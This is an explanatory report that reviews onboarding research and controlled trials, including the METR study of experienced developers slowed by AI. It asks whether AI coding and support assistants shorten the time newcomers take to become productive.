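# Do AI coding and research assistants shorten newcomer onboarding?

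## What onboarding involves and how it is measured

Onboarding is the process by which someone new to a software team becomes able to do useful work there. It tends to take weeks or months. *LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) reports that new developers at the appliance maker Beko typically need guidance for about two months before they can work alone. Beko encourages them to use AI assistants, which are tools built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and code to generate more). An assistant can complete code, answer questions about it or carry out a whole task on request. It is hard to say whether assistants shorten the two months without first establishing what newcomers do in that time.

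### What a newcomer has to acquire

A newcomer first needs accounts, permissions, and a copy of the code that builds and runs on their own machine. They also need to learn what each part of the codebase does and where the important logic sits. The codebase is all the source code of a project, with its tests, settings and documentation. The team's conventions on naming, testing and review also have to be learned, and many of them are unwritten. At some point the newcomer gets a first change accepted, usually through a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it. Newcomers probably take longest to develop the judgement to choose work worth doing and to tell whether a finished piece of it is right.

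A quick first change is a poor sign of how the rest of onboarding will go. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, studied developers in eight Microsoft product groups, using releases from 2009 to 2014. They measured the time to a person's first check-in (a change submitted to the main version of the code) and the ramp-up time, which ends when the person's output reaches the median for existing employees. The correlation between the time to first check-in and the ramp-up time that followed was mostly near zero or weakly negative. New hires caught up first on the number of check-ins, later on lines changed, and last on files changed, so the date when someone counts as ramped up depends on the measure used. This order would make sense if work across many files takes a broader understanding of the code.

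Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months. Of the 405 who answered about missing documentation, 267 said it lengthened the time to a first check-in. Waiting for access and permissions slowed people too. Having a mentor, asking questions early and already knowing the languages and tools generally helped.

### Barriers in open-source projects

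Onboarding is harder in open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. Many newcomers are volunteers, and often no one is responsible for teaching them. In *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014) identified 15 barriers in 20 earlier studies. Social barriers, such as unanswered or rude replies on mailing lists, were the most prominent. Only one study documented trouble setting up a local workspace.

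*Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution in Open Source* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) combined that review with student feedback, written answers from project members and interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. It identified 58 barriers, 45 technical and 13 social. *Let me in* (Steinmacher, Treude and Gerosa, 2018) later sorted a version with 57 barriers into seven categories: the newcomer's own experience and behaviour (11 barriers), communication (11), documentation (11), the code and its architecture (9), orientation, such as finding a mentor (7), the local set-up (4), and submitting a change (4).

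These counts are a poor measure of importance, though. Local set-up accounts for only four of the 57 barriers, yet it was the one people reported most, followed by finding a first task. Older studies probably missed this because most of them relied on archives such as mailing lists, which record ignored messages but not builds that fail on somebody's laptop.

The same group tested better-organised information as a remedy. In *Overcoming Open Source Project Entry Barriers with a Portal for Newcomers* (2016), Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues gave 65 students a month to contribute code to a real project. About half had access to FLOSScoach, a web portal that gathered each project's contribution steps, starter tasks and advice on dealing with the community. After exclusions, the analysis covered 43 students. The portal reduced uncertainty about where to begin and how the process worked, but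 it did not lower the technical barriers. Confidence held steady among the portal's users and fell among the other students. A later review, *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), found that existing software addressed only 18 of the 58 barriers.

### Three generations of assistant

The number of remaining barriers an AI assistant can help with depends heavily on its generation. Completion tools, in use from about 2021, suggest the next line or block as a programmer types. They save typing and looking up syntax, but they don't help someone whose copy of the project won't build. Chat assistants spread from late 2022. A newcomer can paste in a function or an error message and ask what it means, although the early ones could use only the pasted text. Agents, which became common in 2025, carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. They search the codebase, edit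 files, run the tests and use the errors to try again. An agent can attempt the local set-up, the barrier that FLOSScoach did not remove. It can also draft a first change before the newcomer knows how the code is organized. Most of the controlled studies tested tools from 2023 to 2025, so the date of a result matters almost as much as its size.

Part of the appeal of AI tools is that newcomers can avoid interrupting colleagues. Four of the five learners in the study by Kara and colleagues were reluctant to interrupt, and as a group the five relied on AI tools nearly as much as on asking people. Beko's IT director doubted that AI tools could be enough, saying that about a fifth of the code handles the critical business logic and "AI cannot tell you which ..." This is an opinion, not a test result, and Beko's staff helped to write the paper and the company has adopted the paper's onboarding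 tool. But the concern is valid, because the reasons behind a design may not be recorded in any file, and an agent that searches the files would then not find them.

### What newcomers cost their colleagues

Someone who does know the reasons has to take time from other work to explain them. The best-known conclusion drawn from this is Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Training effort grows in proportion to the number of people who join. Coordination effort grows faster because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten.

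In an example from Brooks, three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two continue the work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people with one month to go.

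Five people need 1.4 months to do seven person-months of work, so if training were the only added cost, the job would end after 4.4 months, sooner than the five months the original three would have taken. Brooks concludes that the enlarged team finishes just as late. For that to be true, the other costs (dividing the work again, losing some of it, and testing for longer) must add about three person-months. An assistant that took over all the teaching would therefore remove only part of the delay.

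McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, objected that the law applies only in the last phase of a project. Chaotic projects, he argued, usually have far longer to run than their managers believe, which leaves enough time for new people to be a net help. McConnell also thought it absurd that a two-month-old project should need a month of training. The column offers no measurements of training time, but Beko's figures give this view some support. Senior developers there reported spending 10 to 20 hours on each new hire, and the two experts on an old finance system reported 20 to 40, compared with about 160 hours in a full month of a trainer's time. These hours may understate the burden because they come as interruptions, and both experts said that switching to mentoring was exhausting.

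### Novices, newcomers and outsiders

A novice has little skill or experience in programming. A newcomer is new to a codebase or team but may be a skilled programmer. An outsider comes to the work from another field, such as a biologist who starts writing machine-learning experiments. One person can be all three, and someone who knows one project well becomes a newcomer when they move to another.

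Researchers on onboarding have mostly distinguished novice programmers from newcomers. Steinmacher and colleagues sought interviewees with development experience because they wanted to study the barriers to joining a project, not those to learning to program. The distinction matters because experienced developers can also be slow to onboard. At Microsoft, mid-level and senior hires took about 20% longer than entry-level hires to make their first check-in, and about 22% longer to match existing employees on files changed. They may have received harder tasks, but Rastogi and colleagues did not determine the cause.

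Much of the dispute over AI assistants comes from treating novices, skilled newcomers to a codebase, and outsiders to a field as one group. A tool that supplies general programming knowledge should help a novice a lot and a skilled newcomer rather little. Help with navigating unfamiliar code should matter most to the newcomer and hardly at all to someone who wrote much of that code. An outsider may need both kinds of help, plus the field's standards for what counts as a sound result. A trial on junior developers who have spent a year in the same codebase tests how a tool affects novices or near-novices, not whether it shortens onboarding.

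### A simple learning curve

Even with the right people in a study, faster output is easy to mistake for faster learning. Let y(t) be a newcomer's output after t weeks, as a share of a veteran's, and suppose that

y(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ (tau) is the number of weeks a newcomer takes to close about 63% of the gap. With τ = 8 weeks, output reaches 80% when e^(−t/8) = 0.2, which gives t = 8 × ln 5, or about 12.9 weeks.

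If an assistant doubles the speed of learning, τ falls to 4 and the newcomer reaches 80% in 6.4 weeks. If it instead leaves the speed of learning unchanged but multiplies output by 1.25 throughout, the newcomer needs an unaided level of only 64% (1.25 × 0.64 = 0.80) and gets there in 8 × ln(1/0.36), or about 8.2 weeks.

| Case | Weeks to 80% | Output without the assistant at that point |
|---|---|---|
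| No assistant, τ = 8 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Learning twice as fast, τ = 4 | 6.4 | 80% |
| Output × 1.25, learning unchanged | 8.2 | 64% |

Newcomers reach the 80% line much sooner in both assisted cases, so a manager cannot tell from output alone whether they are learning faster. Measuring their output without the assistant would distinguish the two cases. So would comparing them with veterans who also use it. If veterans also get the multiplier of 1.25, the newcomer in the last row needs the full 12.9 weeks to reach 80% of an assisted veteran's output.

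The model is crude because it uses a single τ, although the Microsoft results suggest a shorter one for check-ins than for files. It also leaves out the set-up period, when output is zero. Adding that period shifts the whole curve to the right. If an agent got the code running a week sooner, the newcomer would reach every later threshold a week sooner without learning any faster.

### Three outcomes, and the evidence for each

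This report distinguishes three outcomes: the newcomer's output with the tool, their comprehension, and the time veterans spend on them. Comprehension means how well a person can explain the code, predict what it will do, and debug it without help. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A newcomer with an agent might submit more changes while understanding less, and veterans might then answer fewer questions but spend the time saved on reviewing those changes.

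Companies use their logs to measure newcomers' output. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) describes work at Google on measuring ramp-up. According to DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a vendor's summary of that work, the researchers checked candidate measures against a survey of more than 3,000 developers. They found that two, coding time per line of code and lines submitted, were valid for whole cohorts but far too noisy for judging individuals. A code-writing assistant directly changes both measures, so their agreement with the survey before such tools spread doesn't guarantee agreement now. The same concern applies to time to tenth pull request, the number of days from a developer's start date to the tenth merged change.

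Comprehension is also hard to measure. Kara and colleagues had five Beko developers learn parts of the finance system from code tours, step-by-step explanations attached to places in the code. An expert had shaped some tours with AI help, and AI alone had generated the others. Quiz scores averaged 83% after the expert-guided tours and 57% after the AI-only ones. But the scores were much closer, at 79% and 76.8%, when a second expert rated the learners' spoken explanations without knowing which tour each had taken. The expert who prepared the guided tours also prepared the quizzes, so the quizzes may well have favoured what those tours covered.

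Randomised trials, which assign the assistant by chance, give the best evidence that the tool caused a difference. But trials are usually short, and a session of an hour or two cannot capture two months of onboarding. Company records cover months of real work, but other things change over the same months. The Google researchers found that remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic slowed ramp-up by three to six weeks, but much besides onboarding had also changed at that time. Surveys are weak evidence on speed because they record people's beliefs about it. However, they are often the only evidence on the time veterans spend on new hires. Beko's figures for hours per new hire, for example, came from asking the veterans.

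## Studies that compare the gains of novices and experts

Several studies since 2023 have found that AI assistants help the least experienced workers most. If that holds for people joining a codebase, assistants should shorten onboarding. But the studies define inexperience quite differently, and the study that comes closest to measuring onboarding is about customer support.

### A ramp-up curve from customer support

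Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, analysed 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. Most of the workers were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding out what was wrong. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. It suggested replies during the chat and linked to the company's internal documentation, and workers could ignore it.

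The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget capped the number of users, so people on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare each worker's change in output with the change among coworkers who did not have the tool yet. One weakness is that managers chose who went first. Workers who eventually got the tool were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, against 1.7 for those who never got it. Adjusting for differences between individuals and for time in the job lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. A small pilot in which the company picked the users at random gave a similar result, although the researchers had no data on its control group and compared the users with everyone else who lacked the tool.

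Workers in the bottom fifth for skill, judged by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they had the tool, resolved 36% more problems an hour with it. Those in the top fifth showed no significant gain. Workers who had been in the job for less than a month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. Each comparison held the other factor constant, so low skill and short tenure each seem to increase the gain. Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly for the most skilled and the longest-serving workers.

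The researchers also plotted output against months in the job. All groups began at about 1.8 resolutions an hour. Workers who never had the assistant took 8 to 10 months to reach about 2.5. Workers who had it from the start reached that rate in two months, and after five months they were resolving more than 3. A third group, who received the assistant in their fifth month, improved at the unassisted pace until then and afterwards improved as fast as those who had always had it.

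By this measure the assistant cut ramp-up time by 75 to 80%, though not necessarily by speeding up learning. The gain for people in their first month, 0.7 resolutions an hour, is as large as the whole climb from 1.8 to 2.5. In the 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided the term "learning curve" because they could not tell whether workers were learning or merely following recommendations. But the assisted group started no higher than the others, and its lead grew over the first months, as one would expect if people were learning the job or how to use the tool. Assisted newcomers also narrowed the gap with veterans who had the same tool, whose output hardly changed.

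The curves compare workers with and without the assistant, but access was not assigned at random, and workers who quit drop out of the curves. About a quarter of workers with less than six months in the job left, and the rate was roughly 40% lower among those with the assistant. If weaker workers are the most likely to quit, the unassisted group loses more of them, and the true gain is somewhat larger than the curves suggest. The assistant's effect on quitting is uncertain, though, because the company may have given access to people it thought likely to stay.

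### What happened during outages

The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours at a time, which gives a rough test of what workers could do without it. During outages, their chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. Workers were hardly any faster in outages one month after getting it, but clearly faster after three months. When the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15% shorter almost at once and stayed that way.

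The gradual build-up looks like learning. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning got faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. But workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Chats also shortened more with the assistant off than with it on, which is odd. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that customers may have brought different problems during outages. They could measure only the length of these chats, so they could not check whether the workers resolved as many problems.

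The outage test is also of limited use for studying onboarding. It compares people with their own earlier performance, so it requires workers who once did the job without the assistant. It provides little evidence about those who had the assistant from their first day, who are the ones who ramped up in two months.

Requests to speak to a manager are the only indication in the records of how the assistant affected veterans' time. Customers made these requests in about 6% of chats before the assistant was introduced, and that share fell by almost a quarter afterward. Managers presumably had fewer chats to take over, but the data cover only the requests and do not show whether managers spent less time coaching.

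### The habits of the best workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passes on the habits of the best workers. Its developer trained it on past support conversations and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Good support workers know things they might struggle to write down as rules, such as when to ask another question before proposing a fix. A model can learn such patterns from examples and show a novice what a good worker would do next, when it is useful. Top performers mostly see suggestions that match what they already do.

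Some of the evidence fits this account well. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the messages of high- and low-skilled workers were, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That is a sizeable change, since a skilled worker's own messages from before and after the assistant scored only 0.67 against each other. The less skilled workers changed their writing more, so the convergence was mainly towards the skilled workers. Workers who followed more of the assistant's suggestions also gained more, from about 10% in the lowest fifth to nearly 25% in the highest.

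The size of the gain also depended on the problem. Chats about the most common topics, payroll and account access, became about 10% shorter. The largest reduction, 14%, was for moderately rare topics, which came up often enough for the model to be useful but not often enough for most individual workers to know them well. When the researchers held a topic's overall frequency constant, the assistant saved the most time on the problems each worker had encountered least. This may be the most useful result for onboarding, because even a skilled newcomer to a codebase has encountered few of its problems.

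A more recent trial raises doubts about earlier findings on experts. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with Alibaba, which gave randomly selected support workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The researchers ranked workers by their customer ratings before the trial. Access raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often with the same problem. Because the company assigned access at random within each group, regression to the mean cannot explain the result.

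If the assistant only suggested what top performers already did, they should have gained nothing, but that doesn't obviously explain why they got worse. Overreliance on bad suggestions is an unlikely cause, since they used the assistant less than half as often as the bottom fifth did. Ni and colleagues found that top performers spent longer in other customers' chats before returning to a customer, and replied more slowly once they did. The researchers believe the tool disrupted routines that had worked well, although they call this evidence suggestive. Programmers rarely serve several customers at once, so they may not have this problem.

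### Programmers

The best-known figure for programmers comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In an experiment in May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelancers to write a small JavaScript HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which was then a code-completion tool. Both groups could search the web. The task was complete when the server passed twelve automatic tests, and participants earned more for finishing faster. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, every later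 estimate from a broader population has been lower.

Peng and colleagues reported that less experienced programmers benefited more. Each additional year of professional coding reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). There was stronger statistical evidence that people who programmed for more hours a day gained more, as did those aged 25 to 44 compared with the rest, so the people who gained most were not typical beginners. The trial is also weak evidence about newcomers, because the freelancers started from a skeleton with almost no existing code to understand.

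In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials of Copilot, again in its code-completion form, covering 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. One trial ran at Microsoft from September 2022 to April 2023, and the other two ran in the second half of 2023, at the consultancy Accenture and at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% range of roughly 6 to 46%). Only the Microsoft trial produced a statistically significant result by itself.

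The 26% estimate applies to people who took up the tool because the company offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders to raise that to 42.5%. At Microsoft and Accenture together, the effect of merely offering Copilot was about 5% and not distinguishable from zero. A manager who only buys licences should expect a gain closer to 5%, at least until most people use the tool.

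Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Developers with shorter tenure completed 39% more pull requests and those with longer tenure 13% more. The gains were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones, and 33% for developers with low output before the trial and 24% for those with high output. All three gaps favour the less experienced, but chance could easily have produced any of them (p = 0.21, 0.13 and 0.65). A simpler comparison of everyone offered Copilot with everyone not offered it shows a clear difference by tenure, with output rising by 15% among shorter-tenure developers and falling by 5% among the others. But shorter-tenure developers were also more likely to adopt Copilot, so this gap reflects both how willing developers were to use the tool and how much they benefited from it.

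Cui and colleagues classed developers as short-tenure if they had been at the company for less than the median time, which was between two and four years. Someone 18 months into a job at Microsoft would therefore count as short-tenure, though most people's onboarding ends long before that. The trial supports a modest claim about relatively junior staff, but it does not isolate the first weeks on a codebase.

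*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on code they had not seen before. Starting with ten files and 474 lines, they had to add a service that logged messages, update the tests and make sure they all passed. A randomly chosen half used three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings and edited code on request. After adjustment for other differences, this group was about 21% faster than the other half, with a wide margin of error.

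Everyone in this trial was new to the code but had been at Google for at least a year and knew its tools and the programming language. The result therefore applies to skilled newcomers whose accounts, permissions and local set-up already work. Engineers who spent more of their day coding appeared to gain more from AI, which doesn't support the idea that the least practised gain most. The difference was large but not statistically significant, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but Peng and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier with a different tool. Regular practice may help people judge AI suggestions quickly.

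| Study | Assistant | Who counted as less experienced | Were they new to the code or product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies, 2020–21 | Workers with poor earlier results; separately, those with few months in the job | The most recent hires were |
| Ni and colleagues | Drafted diagnoses and solutions | Workers with low earlier customer ratings | Not necessarily |
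| Peng and colleagues | Code completion, 2022 | Programmers with fewer years of professional coding | Everyone was, but there was little code to learn |
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion, 2022–23 | Developers below the median tenure, in junior grades, or with low earlier output | Mostly not |
| Paradis and colleagues | Completion and editing on request, 2024 | Engineers in junior grades or with fewer coding hours a day | Everyone was |

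None of the programming trials compares newcomers with people who already know the same codebase. The mechanism seen in customer support may also not carry over fully to programming. The support assistant was trained on conversations like those the workers were having, and it linked to the company's own documents. Copilot was trained on public code on GitHub, so it could pass on the general habits of good programmers, which would help a novice, but not a team's unwritten conventions. An assistant with access to a team's past reviews and design discussions would be more like the one in customer support.

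### Writers, consultants and entrepreneurs

Two experiments from 2023 found a similar narrowing of the gap between less and more skilled workers in other kinds of office work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave some participants ChatGPT for professional writing tasks, and those participants wrote faster and better. Ni and colleagues report that the gains were largest for the less skilled. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues put the productivity gain at 12 to 25% across 18 tasks modelled on everyday consulting. Less skilled consultants accounted for most of the improvement, but access to GPT-4 could make people's work worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

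In both experiments "novice" means someone with low skill at the task. The results therefore leave open whether the same tools help skilled newcomers.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern among entrepreneurs in Kenya. Those who were already most productive benefited most. Cui and colleagues suggest that the type of work may explain the difference, since assistants tend to help the less able when everyone is doing similar tasks. A support worker receives a problem and a suggested answer, but an entrepreneur has to decide which problem to raise and which advice suits the business, and someone with poor judgement may make both choices badly. Newcomers to a codebase are in a similar position once they have to choose their own work.

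### From completing code to carrying out tasks

The assistants in these trials suggested a reply, a few lines of code or a short edit, and a person accepted or rejected each one. Users of agents mostly describe the task and judge the result, and experience should help with both. The novices' advantage could therefore shrink or reverse.

Whether newcomers gain more than experts from an assistant depends heavily on how long each group spends checking its work. Suppose a change takes an experienced developer 4 hours and a newcomer 10, and an agent drafts it in 1 (these figures are invented). If the experienced developer checks and corrects the draft in 1 hour, the job takes 2 hours, a saving of 50%. The newcomer also saves 50% if checking and correcting takes 4 hours. If it takes 6, the newcomer saves only 30% and needs 3.5 times as long as the experienced developer, up from 2.5 times without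 the agent. A newcomer who skips the check finishes in 1 hour and seems to gain the most. A study that counts finished changes could therefore record the largest gains among the people who check least.

There is much less direct evidence on agents than on completion tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco in August and September 2025. One engineer, working with four AI agents, built a digital signature service in nine weeks. The bank had planned for a team of four to build it in 18 weeks, so the project took an eighth of the planned working time. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes, and testing before release found one defect.

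The engineer had more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's own systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the agents multiplied existing expertise but could not replace it. Undocumented agreements between older systems were the most frequent cause of rework, and Beko's IT director doubted that AI could supply this kind of knowledge. A newcomer with the same agents might not have noticed the resulting errors.

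That is only a guess, because no newcomer tried. The study had no comparison group, the engineer was also one of the researchers, and the bank's original plan may have been too cautious. Other people still did the final checks and the accessibility reviews. A single case also can't separate the effect of general skill from that of familiarity with the system, since this engineer had both. Familiarity doesn't guarantee a gain. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer with AI tools.

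User surveys do not fill the gap. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 surveys published between 2023 and 2025 and noted that they contained little about agents.

A reversal is plausible, but this evidence is too weak to establish one. Vilas Boas and colleagues observe that by the time they wrote, agents had become noticeably better than in 2025 at planning work across several code repositories. Better agents would presumably speed up experts further, but they might also help newcomers catch up if the agents' drafts contained fewer errors that only an insider could spot. A fair test would randomly assign agents to some newcomers and some veterans on the same codebase, and would count the hours spent on checking and later repairs, including the hours of colleagues who review the changes.

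## The trial in which experienced developers were slowed down

In early 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial on real codebases that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI. The trial counted the time they spent on corrections after review, but every participant was a veteran, so it did not test newcomers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The slowdown seems to be partly due to how well they knew their code, and some readers concluded that AI would speed up people who are new to a codebase.

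### How the trial worked

The 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects, such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, mostly bug fixes and new features, and split them where possible into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 tasks and forbidden on the other 110.

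On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of these tasks, so the trial tested early agents as well as chat and code completion. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025.

The developers recorded their working time until the change was ready to merge, including time spent on corrections a reviewer asked for. Fixing the list of tasks before random assignment avoids a weakness in the measure Cui and colleagues used, the number of pull requests. AI may lead people to split the same work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without any gain in speed.

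### How METR estimated the slowdown

The tasks varied a lot in size, so a simple comparison of average times would be noisy. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, used as a measure of difficulty, and ε is random error. The coefficient β measures the difference between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast, and e^β − 1 expresses it as a proportional change in time. The estimate of +19% corresponds to β ≈ 0.17. Its 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to a very large one.

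The simple comparison gives a bigger slowdown, 34%, but it doesn't correct for task difficulty as the equation does. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others.

Developers reported their own times, which might have introduced a bias. But on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reports. About 12% of the changes had not gone through review by the end, but the estimated slowdown was still between 14% and 23% under extreme assumptions about the missing review time. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

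### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the coin tosses, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but the best estimate is 119. A group of 34 outside economists predicted a cut of 39%, and a group of 54 outside machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. Both groups had read a detailed description of the trial.

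The developers predicted how long individual tasks would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. They seem to have known roughly where AI was more useful but misjudged how useful it was overall.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks suggest how this could happen. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said working this way took less effort, while others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. People may judge their speed partly by how tired they feel.

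The developers in the trial had years of experience with how long such tasks take in their projects, and they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A newcomer is probably in a worse position to judge, having nothing to compare with, so their opinion that AI helped them settle in faster is weak evidence that it did.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is developers' over-optimism about the AI. They were free to ignore it, and would presumably have done so more often if they had noticed that it was slowing them down.

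Another is that the AI's code was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI-written code. More than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did the work by hand. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks with AI, and waiting for it took another 4%.

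The size of the projects also seems to have mattered. One developer found that AI introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large reorganisation of the code. The remaining two causes are the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about them. Becker and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test the causes separately, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

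### Familiarity with the task and with the code

In the second half of the trial, developers rated each task in advance for how often they had done that type of work and how much reference material they would need. AI slowed them down more on types of task they had done several times before and on tasks they could do entirely from memory. Becker and colleagues describe this as moderate evidence.

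The developers' comments fit the ratings. One used Git hooks for the first time (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change) and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of warning and learned of a helper function "that I didn't even know existed." But a third said AI could not possibly do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

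The ratings describe familiarity with the type of task, not with the codebase. A veteran writing a first Git hook still knows how the project is organised, what its reviewers expect and whom to ask. Everyone in the trial knew the code, so comparing their familiar and less familiar tasks is quite different from comparing veterans with newcomers.

The developers also gave examples of unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. One said that AI often acted like a new contributor to the project and made edits in the wrong place. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, which the developers knew about but which was hard to explain in a prompt. Such knowledge resembles the undocumented agreements between systems that caused rework at Itaú Unibanco.

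### A maintainer's experience with jsdom

Domenic Denicola took part in the trial by working on jsdom, a project of just over a million lines of code that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Denicola took over the project in 2012 and is now its only active maintainer. The trial covered 19 of Denicola's tasks on jsdom, nine of them done with AI, over about a month of weekends in March and April 2025.

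Some tasks done with AI took far longer than estimated. Finding out why the test suite was sometimes slow took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. But estimates were also wrong without AI. One bug fix took 6 minutes instead of 20, and an infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60. Single tasks are very weak evidence of AI's effect, which is why the trial needed so many.

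The agent had particular trouble matching the project's style. Tests in jsdom include a link to the bug they cover, and the neighbouring folders had many examples, but the agent left the link out. It also invented new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user reported. After Denicola improved the prompt, the agent sometimes wrote three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again.

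Much of the work on jsdom is implementing published browser standards. The models tended to write from memory of older versions of those standards. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant, with a made-up value, for a new type of styling rule. Older rules have such constants, but the current standard doesn't include one for this rule.

Denicola knew the history and rejected the constant. A newcomer might well have accepted it, since it followed the pattern of the surrounding code, and would have finished sooner. Denicola, as the project's reviewer, would then have had to catch the mistake. In a trial that timed only the newcomer, AI would have looked helpful.

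### Would newcomers be faster?

METR accepted only people who had actively maintained their project for at least six months, so the trial had no newcomers. Becker and colleagues say the results are consistent with large gains from AI on unfamiliar codebases, which is weaker than saying that such gains exist.

AI might speed up newcomers more than maintainers, who already work quickly without it and so have little time to save. Newcomers are much slower. In earlier work by METR, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues. But the gain also depends on how much longer newcomers take to check the AI's work, as in the earlier example of an agent's draft.

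Suppose a task takes T hours without AI. AI removes a share s of that work but adds c hours of prompting, waiting and checking, so the task takes (1 − s)T + c hours with AI. AI saves time only if sT is greater than c. The table uses a two-hour task for a maintainer and assumes, for illustration, that AI removes 30% of the work. If the task still takes 19% longer with AI, prompting, waiting and checking must add almost an hour.

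| Case | Without AI | Work removed | Time added | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | 0.98 hours | 2.38 hours | +19% |
| Newcomer, same time added | 10 hours | 3 hours | 0.98 hours | 7.98 hours | −20% |
| Newcomer, five times as much added | 10 hours | 3 hours | 4.9 hours | 11.9 hours | +19% |

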